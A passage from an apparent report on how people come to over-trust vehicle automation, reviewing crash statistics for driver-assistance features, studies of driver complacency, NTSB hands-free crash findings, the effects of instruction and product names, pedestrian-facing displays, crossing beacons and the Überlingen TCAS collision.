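The drives in Lees and Lee's simulator lasted 27 minutes, and many other experiments on trust are nearly as short. For example, in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) modelled how trust, perceived risk and mental workload affect people's use of an automated car. Their 16 participants each spent about an hour on the experiment, including questionnaires, and the simulated car never made an error. An hour is enough to record first impressions, but someone who owns a car for years has time to form habits, get annoyed and stop paying attention.

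How much a driver has to get used to depends on what the car does. Blind-spot, lane-departure and forward-collision warnings only alert the driver, who still has to steer or brake. Automatic emergency braking slows or stops the car when the driver does not react enough to a hazard ahead. Continuous assistance, which engineers call partial automation or Level 2, steers and controls the speed while it is switched on. The driver has to supervise it and take over when it fails.

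Drivers also learn about some of these systems much faster than others. In the field test that Lees and Lee cite, a collision warning sounded about once every 100 miles, so an owner might need months to form an opinion of it. When a car steers itself, the driver can judge how well it does so at every bend. If repeated success makes drivers careless, this should happen sooner with continuous assistance than with occasional warnings.

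### Warnings in everyday use

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of the IIHS, analyzed insurance claims from ordinary owners of Honda Accords with a combined forward-collision and lane-departure warning (Claims Journal, 2014). Cars with the warnings had 14% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Claims for injuries to the cars' own occupants were 27% lower, and those for injuries to other road users were 40% lower.

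The warnings seem to have helped, even though drivers had time to tire of them. The size of the benefit is less certain. Injury claims are rarer than damage claims, which makes the larger percentages less reliable, and people who choose a car with warnings may drive more carefully anyway.

Police records give a similar figure for collision warnings. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), run by the non-profit MITRE, pools data from car makers and the US government. It found that forward-collision warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 13%, according to the Australian car site CarExplore.

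Some owners switch warnings off, which would make this figure an underestimate of what the warning does for those who keep it on. PARTS compares cars by their equipment, so a car with a disabled warning still counts as equipped. If a quarter of owners had switched the warning off, and they otherwise crashed as often as everyone else, the reduction among the rest would be

13% ÷ 0.75 ≈ 17%.

Carmakers can limit the problem through design. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, drivers can't turn off the collision warning. They can turn off emergency braking, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

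A blind-spot warning is especially likely to replace a check that drivers used to make. If the light in the mirror has been right for a year, a driver may assume the lane is empty whenever it is unlit and stop looking over her shoulder. Drivers may treat a silent reversing alert the same way. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* lists blind-spot detection and rear crash prevention among the features that reduce crashes on real roads, so any loss of care has not cancelled their benefit.

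But these reductions can't show how many owners still turn their heads, because a mediocre warning could prevent as many crashes as an excellent one if its users were more careful. To separate the effect of the warning from that of the drivers' care, researchers would have to film the same drivers when they first got the warning and again months later. The most useful footage would be of lane changes with the light off, since a lit warning prompts a look anyway.

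### Emergency braking

The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. MITRE (2025) describes a PARTS study of 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states, covering cars from model years 2015 to 2023. Emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction grew from 46% in cars from 2015 to 2017 to 52% in cars from 2021 to 2023, so the technology seems to have improved faster than drivers learned to rely on it.

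For every 100 front-to-rear crashes in cars with neither system, about 87 would still happen with a warning alone, and about 51 with a warning and automatic braking. Braking may not explain the whole difference, because cars that have it may also have newer sensors. Still, it has the advantage that the car can brake even if the driver distrusts the warning, misses it or reacts too late.

Drivers could have become less careful and still be safer overall. Let c be the increase in emergencies caused by less careful driving, and e the share of emergencies in which the system prevents a crash. A 49% reduction then means that

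(1 + c) × (1 − e) = 0.51.

| Increase in emergencies (c) | Share the system must prevent (e) |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 20% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 74.5% |

The crash figures are consistent with every row of this table, so they can't rule out over-reliance. But the halving of crashes already includes the effect of any over-reliance. If the system prevents 57.5% of crashes, drivers would have to get into about 2.35 times as many emergencies as before to cancel its benefit.

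Insurance data also show reductions, though smaller ones. HLDI compared Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 with different bundles of features. The simplest bundle, with emergency braking and a collision warning, reduced damage claims by 13% and injury claims by 9%, according to Roads & Bridges' *Which Driver Assistance Features Are Actually Reducing Crashes?*. The fullest bundle reduced them by 39% and 21%, as BriefGlance's *Mazda's Safety Tech Bundles Drive Compounding Crash Reduction* reports.

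The extra features may not explain the whole difference. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* notes that the larger bundles also had more advanced versions of the older features. The additions included adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warning and prevention, pedestrian detection, an alert for inattentive drivers, and automatic braking in reverse (HLDI, 2025). BriefGlance singles out front braking with pedestrian detection and rear braking as the most effective individual technologies. Both can act without the driver, so the Mazda results are weak evidence of whether drivers heed warnings.

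The 13% is also hard to compare with the 49%. A front-to-rear crash is exactly what emergency braking is meant to prevent, while damage claims include many other kinds of accident. (Honda's warnings appeared to reduce damage claims by 14%, slightly more than Mazda's braking did, but the cars, owners and years were different.)

Sensors make a damaged car more expensive to repair, so insurers' losses can fall by less than the number of claims. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI’s Moore Says Crash Avoidance Systems Lower Overall Losses* (2026) reports HLDI data showing higher costs per claim but far fewer claims, and lower losses overall. If claims fell by 20% and each cost 10% more, for example, insurers would pay out only 12% less. For a driver who wants to know whether the system prevents crashes, the number of claims is the better measure.

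The results are less encouraging for Anna on the kerb. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports that braking systems with pedestrian detection reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars by 9%. This was the first statistically significant effect that PARTS had found on these crashes. Anna can't see which cars have the system, and if half of them did, her risk of such a crash would fall by only about 4.5%. She benefits whether or not she trusts the system, but she would be unwise to step out sooner because of it.

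### Getting used to a car that steers

Drivers' trust in continuous assistance settles long before they have seen everything the system can do. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-month study of 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control. They drove the same route ten times, and their trust levelled off after the fifth drive.

The drivers had read about the system's limits in the owner's manual, but tended to forget any that they didn't meet on the road. Familiarity may therefore make a driver's understanding of a system more detailed but less accurate. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met, rather than by time or distance. Someone who has driven 10,000 motorway miles with the system may still have little experience of using it when a car is stopped in the lane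 ahead.

In many studies on real roads, drivers were also more likely to do something unrelated to driving when the car was steering, according to a research review in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). They used phones and built-in screens more, and both their average and longest glances away from the road were longer.

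Not all of that distraction is due to automation. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* cites an analysis of ordinary driving that found visible distractions in 52% of the footage. Drivers who check their phones with the assistance on may have done so before they had it. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* mentions an on-road study that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partly automated driving.

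That paper's own evidence is more worrying. It comes from interviews with users of two Tesla systems, Autopilot and a trial version of the more ambitious Full Self-Driving (FSD). Some said they had become complacent with Autopilot over time. One reported driving 44 miles without looking up, and others did things like work on a laptop. The interviews gave no sign of similar complacency with the FSD trial, possibly because many people considered it more error-prone.

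Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) show in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* how both tendencies can exist in the same driver. In 2024 they interviewed 17 people who had used FSD for at least six months, 15 of whom had it on at least 90% of the time. Most said they had grown more at ease with it. One drove only about a mile of a 600-mile trip by hand, and another said long drives had become less tiring.

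Some drivers had become too relaxed. One admitted to falling asleep for a few seconds on the highway. Another said that on long drives "you could zone out" and forget that you were driving. Several had lost confidence in their own driving, including one who felt nervous when switching back to manual control. We can't tell from the interviews whether their skills had declined, because a competent driver might also feel clumsy next to a system that seems to detect everything.

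One participant reported feeling more comfortable with the system because the car sometimes slowed for pedestrians the participant had not yet noticed. The system may detect pedestrians better than a person does, but a driver who has stopped scanning the pavement would have the same experience and couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Errors made drivers pay attention again. One participant had driven through certain intersections about a hundred times, and the car behaved the same way roughly 98 times before doing something unexpected. This person never fully trusted the system and stayed ready to take over. Another had to relearn what the car could do after software updates. At a 2% error rate, someone who drove through one such intersection on a daily commute would be surprised about once every 50 trips, often enough to stay wary. A driver whose car did something unexpected only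 once in ten years would not have such regular reminders.

Mukherjee and colleagues recruited their 17 participants through social media and personal referrals, so the participants probably like the system more than most owners do. People who disliked it would have stopped using it before the six months were up. The interviews are good evidence that ease and lost confidence occur, but not of how common either is.

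Larger surveys have a different weakness, which is that they rely on drivers' own accounts. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, drivers said they monitored the car's performance most of the time and rarely texted, slept or watched videos. The paper contrasts these answers with studies and videos of people who fooled the steering-wheel sensor or left the driver's seat. Respondents may have wanted to look responsible, and people don't remember what they failed to look at. Even so, respondents reported doing more secondary tasks with the automation on.

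*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) treats understanding a system's limits as separate from both trusting the system and actually using it. A driver can understand the limits well and still spend the drive looking at a screen, so asking drivers what they know about a system isn't enough to establish how they use it.

### Watching an obstacle without acting

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether distraction is the whole problem, in which case car makers could solve it by making drivers look at the road. On a Swedish track, a safety driver with controls in the back seat simulated the automation, so the car drove very reliably for half an hour. Then the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

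Of the 76 drivers in the main comparison, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while they were looking at it.

The 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) had good reason to know that they might have to act. All of them had received instructions about the system's limits, with examples such as objects in the lane, and 60 had classroom training. If they looked away for too long or too often, the car prompted them to watch the road. Thirty also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to the crash rate or to how fast people responded.

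The drivers also had time to react. The obstacle was visible over the crest of a hill about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car ahead then hid it until about three seconds before impact, which at 70 km/h left 60 metres to brake or steer around it. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel.

Afterwards, 95% of the people who crashed said they had expected the car to respond to the obstacle. They saw it but waited for the automation to act. All of them also reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, and no driver who reported low trust crashed. The researchers asked about trust only after the event, so the answers may partly reflect it. But hitting an obstacle seems unlikely to make people report more trust than they had felt.

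Relying on one's own perception therefore means judging what one sees as well as looking. These drivers still had their eyes on the road, but they left it to the automation to judge whether anything needed doing, so their looking provided no second check on it at that moment. The same could happen to Anna if she saw a car approaching while her phone indicated that it was safe to cross, and assumed that the phone had already taken the car into account.

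The results may overstate the danger, because people on a test track with researchers in the back seat may have believed that somebody would intervene, and an inflatable car is less frightening than a real one. They may also understate it, because these drivers had known the system for only half an hour. An owner with a year of uneventful trips would have more reason to expect the car to handle the situation.

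*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* gives similar evidence from a simulator. Drivers reacted later to hazards when the car was steering, and had less time left before a collision. There was no consistent difference in when they first looked at the hazard. In manual driving, most adjusted their speed or position before the danger fully developed. Some of the delay with automation must come from moving hands and feet back to the controls, but this delay is also part of the risk of hands-free driving.

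### Two hands-free crashes

In 2024, two Ford Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving mode, hit stationary cars on American highways and killed three people. NTSB investigators could examine over-reliance in unusual detail because cameras in the cars tracked the drivers' eyes.

In the San Antonio crash, the driver was travelling at almost 75 mph at night and looking for directions to a charging station on the car's screen. The road was lit, and the stopped Honda was in his line of sight for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just swerved around it. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and neither he nor the car braked.

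The driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and what he told Ford afterwards showed that he understood how BlueCruise worked. The NTSB therefore attributed his inattention to over-reliance and complacency rather than ignorance. Its investigators did not interview him, though, so they inferred this from his record and his eye movements.

The camera was supposed to prevent this kind of inattention. It sounded an alert after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds, and did so twice in the last half-minute. At 75 mph, a car travels about 167 metres in five seconds. Each brief glance at the road also reset the timer, so a driver could in principle look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for hours without an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time.

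Such short glances are of little use when a driver expects nothing to happen. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people could spot a hazard in a clip lasting less than half a second when half of the clips contained one. In another experiment, only 1% of the scenes had hazards, and people given a brief look missed 57% of the obvious ones. The second experiment is much closer to the situation of a driver whose car has steered safely for 11,000 miles.

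Ford designed the car's cruise control to miss some stopped vehicles in order to avoid false alarms. Above 65 mph, it did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. The sensors could misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car at that speed, and Ford worried that braking suddenly for nothing would endanger the traffic behind. The manual did not mention this limit. Emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect current versions to recognise a stationary car in such conditions.

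So the system was least able to help in the situation that motorway drivers meet least often. Few owners would discover this limit from their own driving, and those who did might discover it in a crash.

The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about trust because the NTSB names over-reliance as only one of several causes. The driver had also been drinking, had probably been using her phone, and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The camera recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds, but an eye-tracking record can make a distracted driver look attentive. When investigators held a phone at the top of the steering wheel in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

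### Whether continuous assistance prevents crashes

Crash rates are a fairer test of whether a system does more harm than good than two individual crashes, because nobody files a report when the system keeps a tired driver in the lane. The IIHS compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 with and without continuous assistance. Cars that had only warnings and emergency braking had no higher crash rates, after allowing for differences such as headlights and visibility. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI Research Sees Little Benefit from Partial Automation in Preventing Crashes* (2024) likens continuous assistance to power windows and heated seats.

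This is the best available sign that over-reliance has cancelled a benefit, but it isn't proof. The steering may have prevented some crashes while distraction caused about as many others, or it may have made little difference either way. Drivers also use it for only part of their mileage. If they had it on for a fifth of their driving, and it cut crashes by 20% during that time, total crashes would fall by only 4%, which a study could easily miss. The cars were also fairly old, and newer systems may do better or worse.

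Comparing miles driven with the assistance on and off would not isolate its effect, because drivers tend to use it in easy conditions, such as on a clear motorway in daylight, where they would have had few crashes anyway. People who pay for automation also differ from other drivers. They may drive more, or enjoy testing its limits. A good experiment would give the system to a random half of a large group of drivers and follow all of them for a year or more. Towards the end, it would switch the assistance off and measure how well both halves drove without it.

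Official crash counts are no substitute, because they depend heavily on who reports the crashes. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required makers to report serious crashes if continuous assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford 35.

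Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which is how it learned of 83% of its cases. Ford's cars didn't even transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and the company heard about the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes. A maker that looks harder for crashes will therefore seem more dangerous.

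The reports also give little information about why a driver failed to act. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly on, but parts of the federal records were blacked out. News coverage of the opposite of over-reliance can look much the same. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a driver who had overruled the automation. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports nearly 50 special NHTSA investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, but that figure means little without the number of miles driven.

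For pedestrians, the most troubling reports concern red lights. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after reports of traffic violations, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. When a car doesn't brake for a red light, a pedestrian's safety depends on the driver, who may have stopped watching for red lights months ago.

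## Whether instruction, standards and law can stand in for experience

Experience is a slow and sometimes dangerous way to learn where a system fails. The maker could explain the system's limits beforehand. Makers could also agree on common signals so that people have fewer to learn, and lawmakers could settle which signal to obey. Any of these might lead people to trust a new system without years of use, but the system would not necessarily deserve that trust.

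### Explaining a display to pedestrians

In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021) had 32 people aged 23 to 68 cross in front of a Toyota Prius in an underground car park. The driver sat on the left behind mirror film, so the car seemed to have nobody in the right-hand seat, where drivers in Japan normally sit.

Each participant encountered the car 20 times. In the first five encounters, a person in the right-hand seat pretended to drive and waved them across. In the next five, that seat was empty. In the third five, the researchers added a display that lit up with a Japanese word meaning "won't move" once the car had stopped. Before the last five, they used a document and a demonstration to explain that the message would appear when the car had detected a pedestrian and stopped, and would blink twice before the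 car set off.

| Version of the car | Strongly agreed its intention was easy to understand | Strongly agreed its behaviour was easy to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waves | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| No driver, no display | 22.5% | 18.1% |
| Display, not explained | 54.4% | 42.5% |
| Display, explained | 66.3% | 60.6% |

In 60.0% of encounters with the waving driver, participants strongly agreed that they trusted the car, compared with 21.3% with the empty seat and 39.4% with the unexplained display. After the display was explained, their trust no longer differed significantly from their trust in the car with a driver. Hesitation hardly changed, with participants denying it in 65.0% of encounters before the explanation and 68.1% after it.

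The order was the same for everybody. By the time participants heard the explanation, they had already crossed safely in front of this car 15 times, five of them with the display, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The car also stopped every time, as the researchers had told participants it would. Because nothing went wrong in the car park, the ratings can't show whether the explanation led people to trust the display correctly or blindly.

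Liu and colleagues argue that instruction should cover a display's limits as well as its meaning, but their instructions to participants described only how the display behaves when everything works. The participants in Leeds had also read an explanation that mentioned no exceptions, and 19 of 53 were in the road when the light was wrong.

It doesn't take much to raise trust in this way. Marcus and colleagues gave the people in their survey a paragraph about external displays and a picture of one. Three-quarters then said they would trust a driverless car more if it had the display, though they had never seen it work. (A fifth said they would trust the car less.)

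### Two introductions to the same car

Instruction can also lower trust, which is sometimes useful. In a German simulator study, Körber, Baseler and Bengler introduced 40 people to a car that drove itself on a motorway but could ask them to take over. The introduction was meant to promote trust in some participants and lower it in others.

The low-trust and high-trust groups received similar preparation. According to FAAC's *Driver Research*, a blog post from a simulator company, both groups watched the same video, except that the low-trust group's version ended with a driver taking over in an undramatic situation. Both groups read that a take-over was possible, but the low-trust group's text added that it could happen at any time, and the high-trust group's that it was unlikely. Both groups then practised a take-over, the high-trust group on an empty road and the low-trust group while avoiding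 a broken-down car at short notice.

During the 17-minute drive that followed, the high-trust group spent less time looking at the road and more looking at a distracting task than the low-trust group. When the car reached an obstacle it couldn't handle, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later. At 100 km/h, a car travels 32 metres in that time. Six people in the high-trust group crashed, and nobody in the low-trust group did. If each group had 20 people, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

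The low-trust group had also rehearsed something very close to the emergency, and may have done better because of that practice, whatever they had read. Like Kraus and colleagues' second experiment, this study combined explanation with practice, so it supports safely showing people a failure at least as much as it supports describing one.

Lower trust also had a drawback. A driver of this kind of car may do other things until it signals the driver to take over, and someone who watches the road the whole time loses most of that benefit. The low-trust group's caution helped because an emergency came within 17 minutes.

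### When instruction calibrates trust

Instruction that makes people more confident about everything has failed to calibrate their trust, even if every sentence in it is true.

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) hid the logos on a Cadillac with continuous assistance and taught 90 drivers to use it. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do and how convenient it was. The other half learned about the same system as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials contained the same safety information.

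All but two of the 90 participants understood that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road. Before driving, however, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, including a deer walking towards the lane. All the materials said that the system did not respond to vehicles beside the car, but even after a drive of about 35 minutes, only 44% of the AutonoDrive group answered a question about this correctly, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group.

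The groups also drove differently. In the stretches the researchers analysed, the AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time and the DriveAssist group 77%. When the car unexpectedly handed back control, 23% of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. However, the groups did not differ significantly on the four-second limit the researchers had chosen beforehand (p = 0.22).

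Half an hour of uneventful driving undid part of the DriveAssist group's careful introduction. After the drive, the groups differed in three of the collision situations instead of eight, but this was because the DriveAssist group had become more confident in five of the eight, not because experience had corrected what the materials got wrong. The share of that group who wrongly expected the car to slow for a tight curve when the driver had set too high a speed rose from 27% to 62%.

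An earlier simulator study that Singer and Jenness describe had a different result. Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people an accurate description of adaptive cruise control, one that left out its problems, or one that added problems it didn't have. Over three drives in six weeks, people's beliefs about the system became more accurate. Those who had read the description that omitted the problems lost trust with each drive and ended with the least. Presumably they encountered those problems on these drives, whereas the Cadillac drivers were on an easy motorway. If so, overselling eventually reduces trust in the maker, but only among customers who encounter the system's limits.

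Some participants learned from a researcher who demonstrated the Cadillac on the road, and they found this more useful than others found the video or the booklet. Yet only 70% of them knew that the system would steer only on limited-access highways, compared with 97% of everyone else. They also kept their feet away from the pedals for longest and were the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds. A smooth demonstration gives people only a short run of correct signals, and these participants seem to have learned about as much as such a run can teach.

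### Product names

Singer and Jenness changed the name and the text together, so the name alone may have had little effect. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) comes closer to isolating the name's effect. In this telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, each person heard two of five real product names and judged what would be safe to do while the system was on.

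The drivers were not told which company made each system or how it worked. According to NOLN's *IIHS Report*, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others. Many of the drivers must have already heard of Tesla's Autopilot, though, so the product's reputation may explain part of the effect.

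A name can also lead people to underestimate what a system can do. One of the other four names was "Super Cruise". That system, which was in the Cadillac in Singer and Jenness's study, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. At most a third of the people who heard the name thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel.

Regulators now treat the names of driver-assistance systems as a safety matter. The California DMV found Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its sales licence by dropping the Autopilot name in California and making clearer when Full Self-Driving needs supervision (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing*, 2026).

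In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Germany had called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026), and *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) connects the change to Tesla's efforts to get the system approved in Europe. Tesla still sells it in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". If new owners in Europe and the United States turn out to watch the road differently, the name will be only one possible cause, because the roads, rules and buyers also differ.

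### Where common signals stand

Instruction has to reach each person separately, and pedestrians never get a manual for the cars they meet. With a common standard, they would at least have only one display to learn.

In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) analysed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, together with patents, working vehicles and regulations, to see whether the field is moving towards agreement. Reviewers of the research broadly agree that displays should be simple and describe what the vehicle is doing or about to do, without telling pedestrians what to do. They still disagree about whether vehicles need displays at all, given how much people can tell from a vehicle's motion.

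Most of the national rules for automated vehicles concern marker lamps, which show only that the car is driving itself.

| Country or body | What it has produced |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Rules on automated vehicles that cover distinctive lighting in automated mode (2024) |
| China | A draft national standard for marker lamps (2023) |
| SAE, an engineering standards body | A recommended practice for marker lamps (2019) |
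| ISO, the international standards organisation | Ergonomic guidance on external visual communication (2025) |
| United States and Canada | General lighting rules that restrict the colours and flashing patterns of any lamp on a car |
| United Nations vehicle rules | A requirement that symbols projected onto the road be white |

Robotaxi companies do not share a common display either. Waymo put LED domes on its cars' roofs in 2020 so that passengers could find their car. By 2023 the domes also showed yellow and green symbols about people crossing or getting in and out, and warned cyclists that a door was about to open. Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. In China, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai communicate mainly through the car's movement, and Tran and colleagues found no public record of either company using displays widely.

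The signal closest to becoming a standard gives Anna very little help. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lamps, but these show her only that a computer is driving, not whether the car will stop. They may even mislead her. Some pedestrians expect automated cars to give way and could mistake the lamps for permission to cross.

A standard for displays that announce stopping would let people combine their experience of different makers' cars. Suppose Anna has met 200 correct displays, 40 from each of five makers. If each maker has its own design, her 40 correct displays from one maker are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.2% for that design. If all five share a design and fail equally often, she can count all 200 together, and the upper limit falls to 1.5%. But cars with identical lights can have very different sensors, so she can pool her experience only if the standard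 also controls when the display may light up and how often it may be wrong.

Tran and colleagues suggest a minimum standard that every vehicle must meet, with room for additions. They compare it to the rules for indicators, which tightly regulate colour and flashing rate but let shape vary from car to car. One design might serve everyone on the road. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested a slowly pulsing cyan light band with 40 people in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and the band raised their trust and sense of safety in all three roles. But the automated car in these scenes always gave way. In Lee and colleagues' study, where cars sometimes slowed only for a queue, a similar band made no difference to whether people crossed.

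### New beacons at pedestrian crossings

New official signals partly test the cell of the two-by-two table where a warning is unfamiliar but institutionally backed. Two American examples are the pedestrian hybrid beacon and the rectangular rapid-flashing beacon, which flashes yellow lights beside a crossing when somebody presses a button. The records mostly concern drivers, but whether a pedestrian would be right to trust a beacon depends on how drivers behave.

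Drivers can respond quickly to an unfamiliar warning, evidently without years of practice. Shurbutt and Van Houten (2010) studied rapid-flashing beacons in St. Petersburg, Florida, at crossings where fewer than a fifth of drivers had been giving way. With the beacons, about four-fifths did, and the share was still about that high two years later. The drivers may not have needed the city's authority to respond, because bright flashing lights make a pedestrian easier to notice no matter who installed them.

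In Texas, Fitzpatrick, Brewer and Avelar (2014) found that 98% of drivers gave way to pedestrians at ordinary traffic signals, 89% at hybrid beacons and 86% at rapid-flashing beacons. More drivers gave way in cities with many beacons of a given type, and at hybrid beacons that had been in place longer. Official backing and a clear signal seem to be enough to make most drivers give way at a new device, and familiarity may persuade some of the others. But the cities could differ in other ways, and engineers may have put the oldest beacons where drivers were already used to pedestrians.

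Hybrid beacons also confuse some drivers, as Britain's panda crossing did. Some mistake an idle, dark beacon for a broken traffic light and stop. Others wait through the whole flashing red phase, although they may go on after stopping if the crossing is clear. These mistakes mostly cause delays. The 11% of drivers in Texas who did not give way matter more to pedestrians, who still have to look before crossing. If each driver independently had an 11% chance of not giving way, then with two cars approaching, a pedestrian would meet at least one such driver in about a fifth of crossings (1 − 0.89²).

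### The collision over Überlingen

When two official instructions contradict each other, a person can't tell which to follow from their institutional backing alone. This happened on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev with many schoolchildren on board and a DHL cargo Boeing approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany.

Both aircraft had TCAS, an automatic system that warns crews of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. The two units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A controller in Zurich, handling two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, its TCAS instructed the crew to climb. They kept descending, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their TCAS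 had instructed. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so it would have stayed level if its crew had ignored TCAS. The possibilities, simplified, were these.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing ignores TCAS and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They separate | They separate |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They collide | They separate |

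Either source of instructions could have saved the two crews if both had put it first. The German investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so each crew could have had good reason to think it was doing the right thing. Increasing only one crew's trust in TCAS would not have been a dependable remedy, because each crew's safety depended on what the other believed.

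Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in a similar way, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS called for a climb. It was daylight, and the pilots avoided each other by sight.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

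The rule settles which instruction comes first, but it can't guarantee that pilots follow it. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reported that, in radar data from the Boston area, only about one response in eight was as prompt and strong as TCAS's designers had assumed. Most of the other pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and about a quarter went the opposite way. Some had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the instruction unnecessary. The figures are nearly two decades old, and pilots may comply better today.

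### What a rule costs when the machine is wrong

TCAS can be wrong. For example, it relies on the height that the other aircraft reports, so a faulty report could lead it to send a crew towards that aircraft. A crew that obeys at once has little time to notice the error.

Suppose a share e of instructions are wrong. Left to their own judgement, crews would catch a share c of the wrong ones, but would also override a share o of the right ones by mistake. Judgement then beats obedience only if

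e × c > (1 − e) × o.

In a made-up example, 1 instruction in 1,000 is wrong and crews catch half of the wrong ones, but they also override 1 in 100 of the correct ones. Over 100,000 instructions, their judgement prevents 50 errors and causes 999. Always obeying is much better here, even though it lets through 50 errors that crews would have caught. Using judgement would be better only if crews overrode fewer than about 1 in 2,000 correct instructions.

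The sum treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is roughly right for pilots, because disobeying a correct instruction in the air can kill. Anna loses only a few seconds at the kerb if she ignores a correct "safe to cross", and she can often see the approaching car, whereas a pilot at night may not see the other aircraft. A law requiring pedestrians to obey every signal from a crossing aid would therefore be a poor equivalent of the TCAS rule. A closer equivalent would give "wait" priority whenever two signals disagree, just as a faulty traffic light defaults to flashing red. Anna would then know to stay where she was if a robotaxi's display showed "safe to cross" while the pedestrian light was red.
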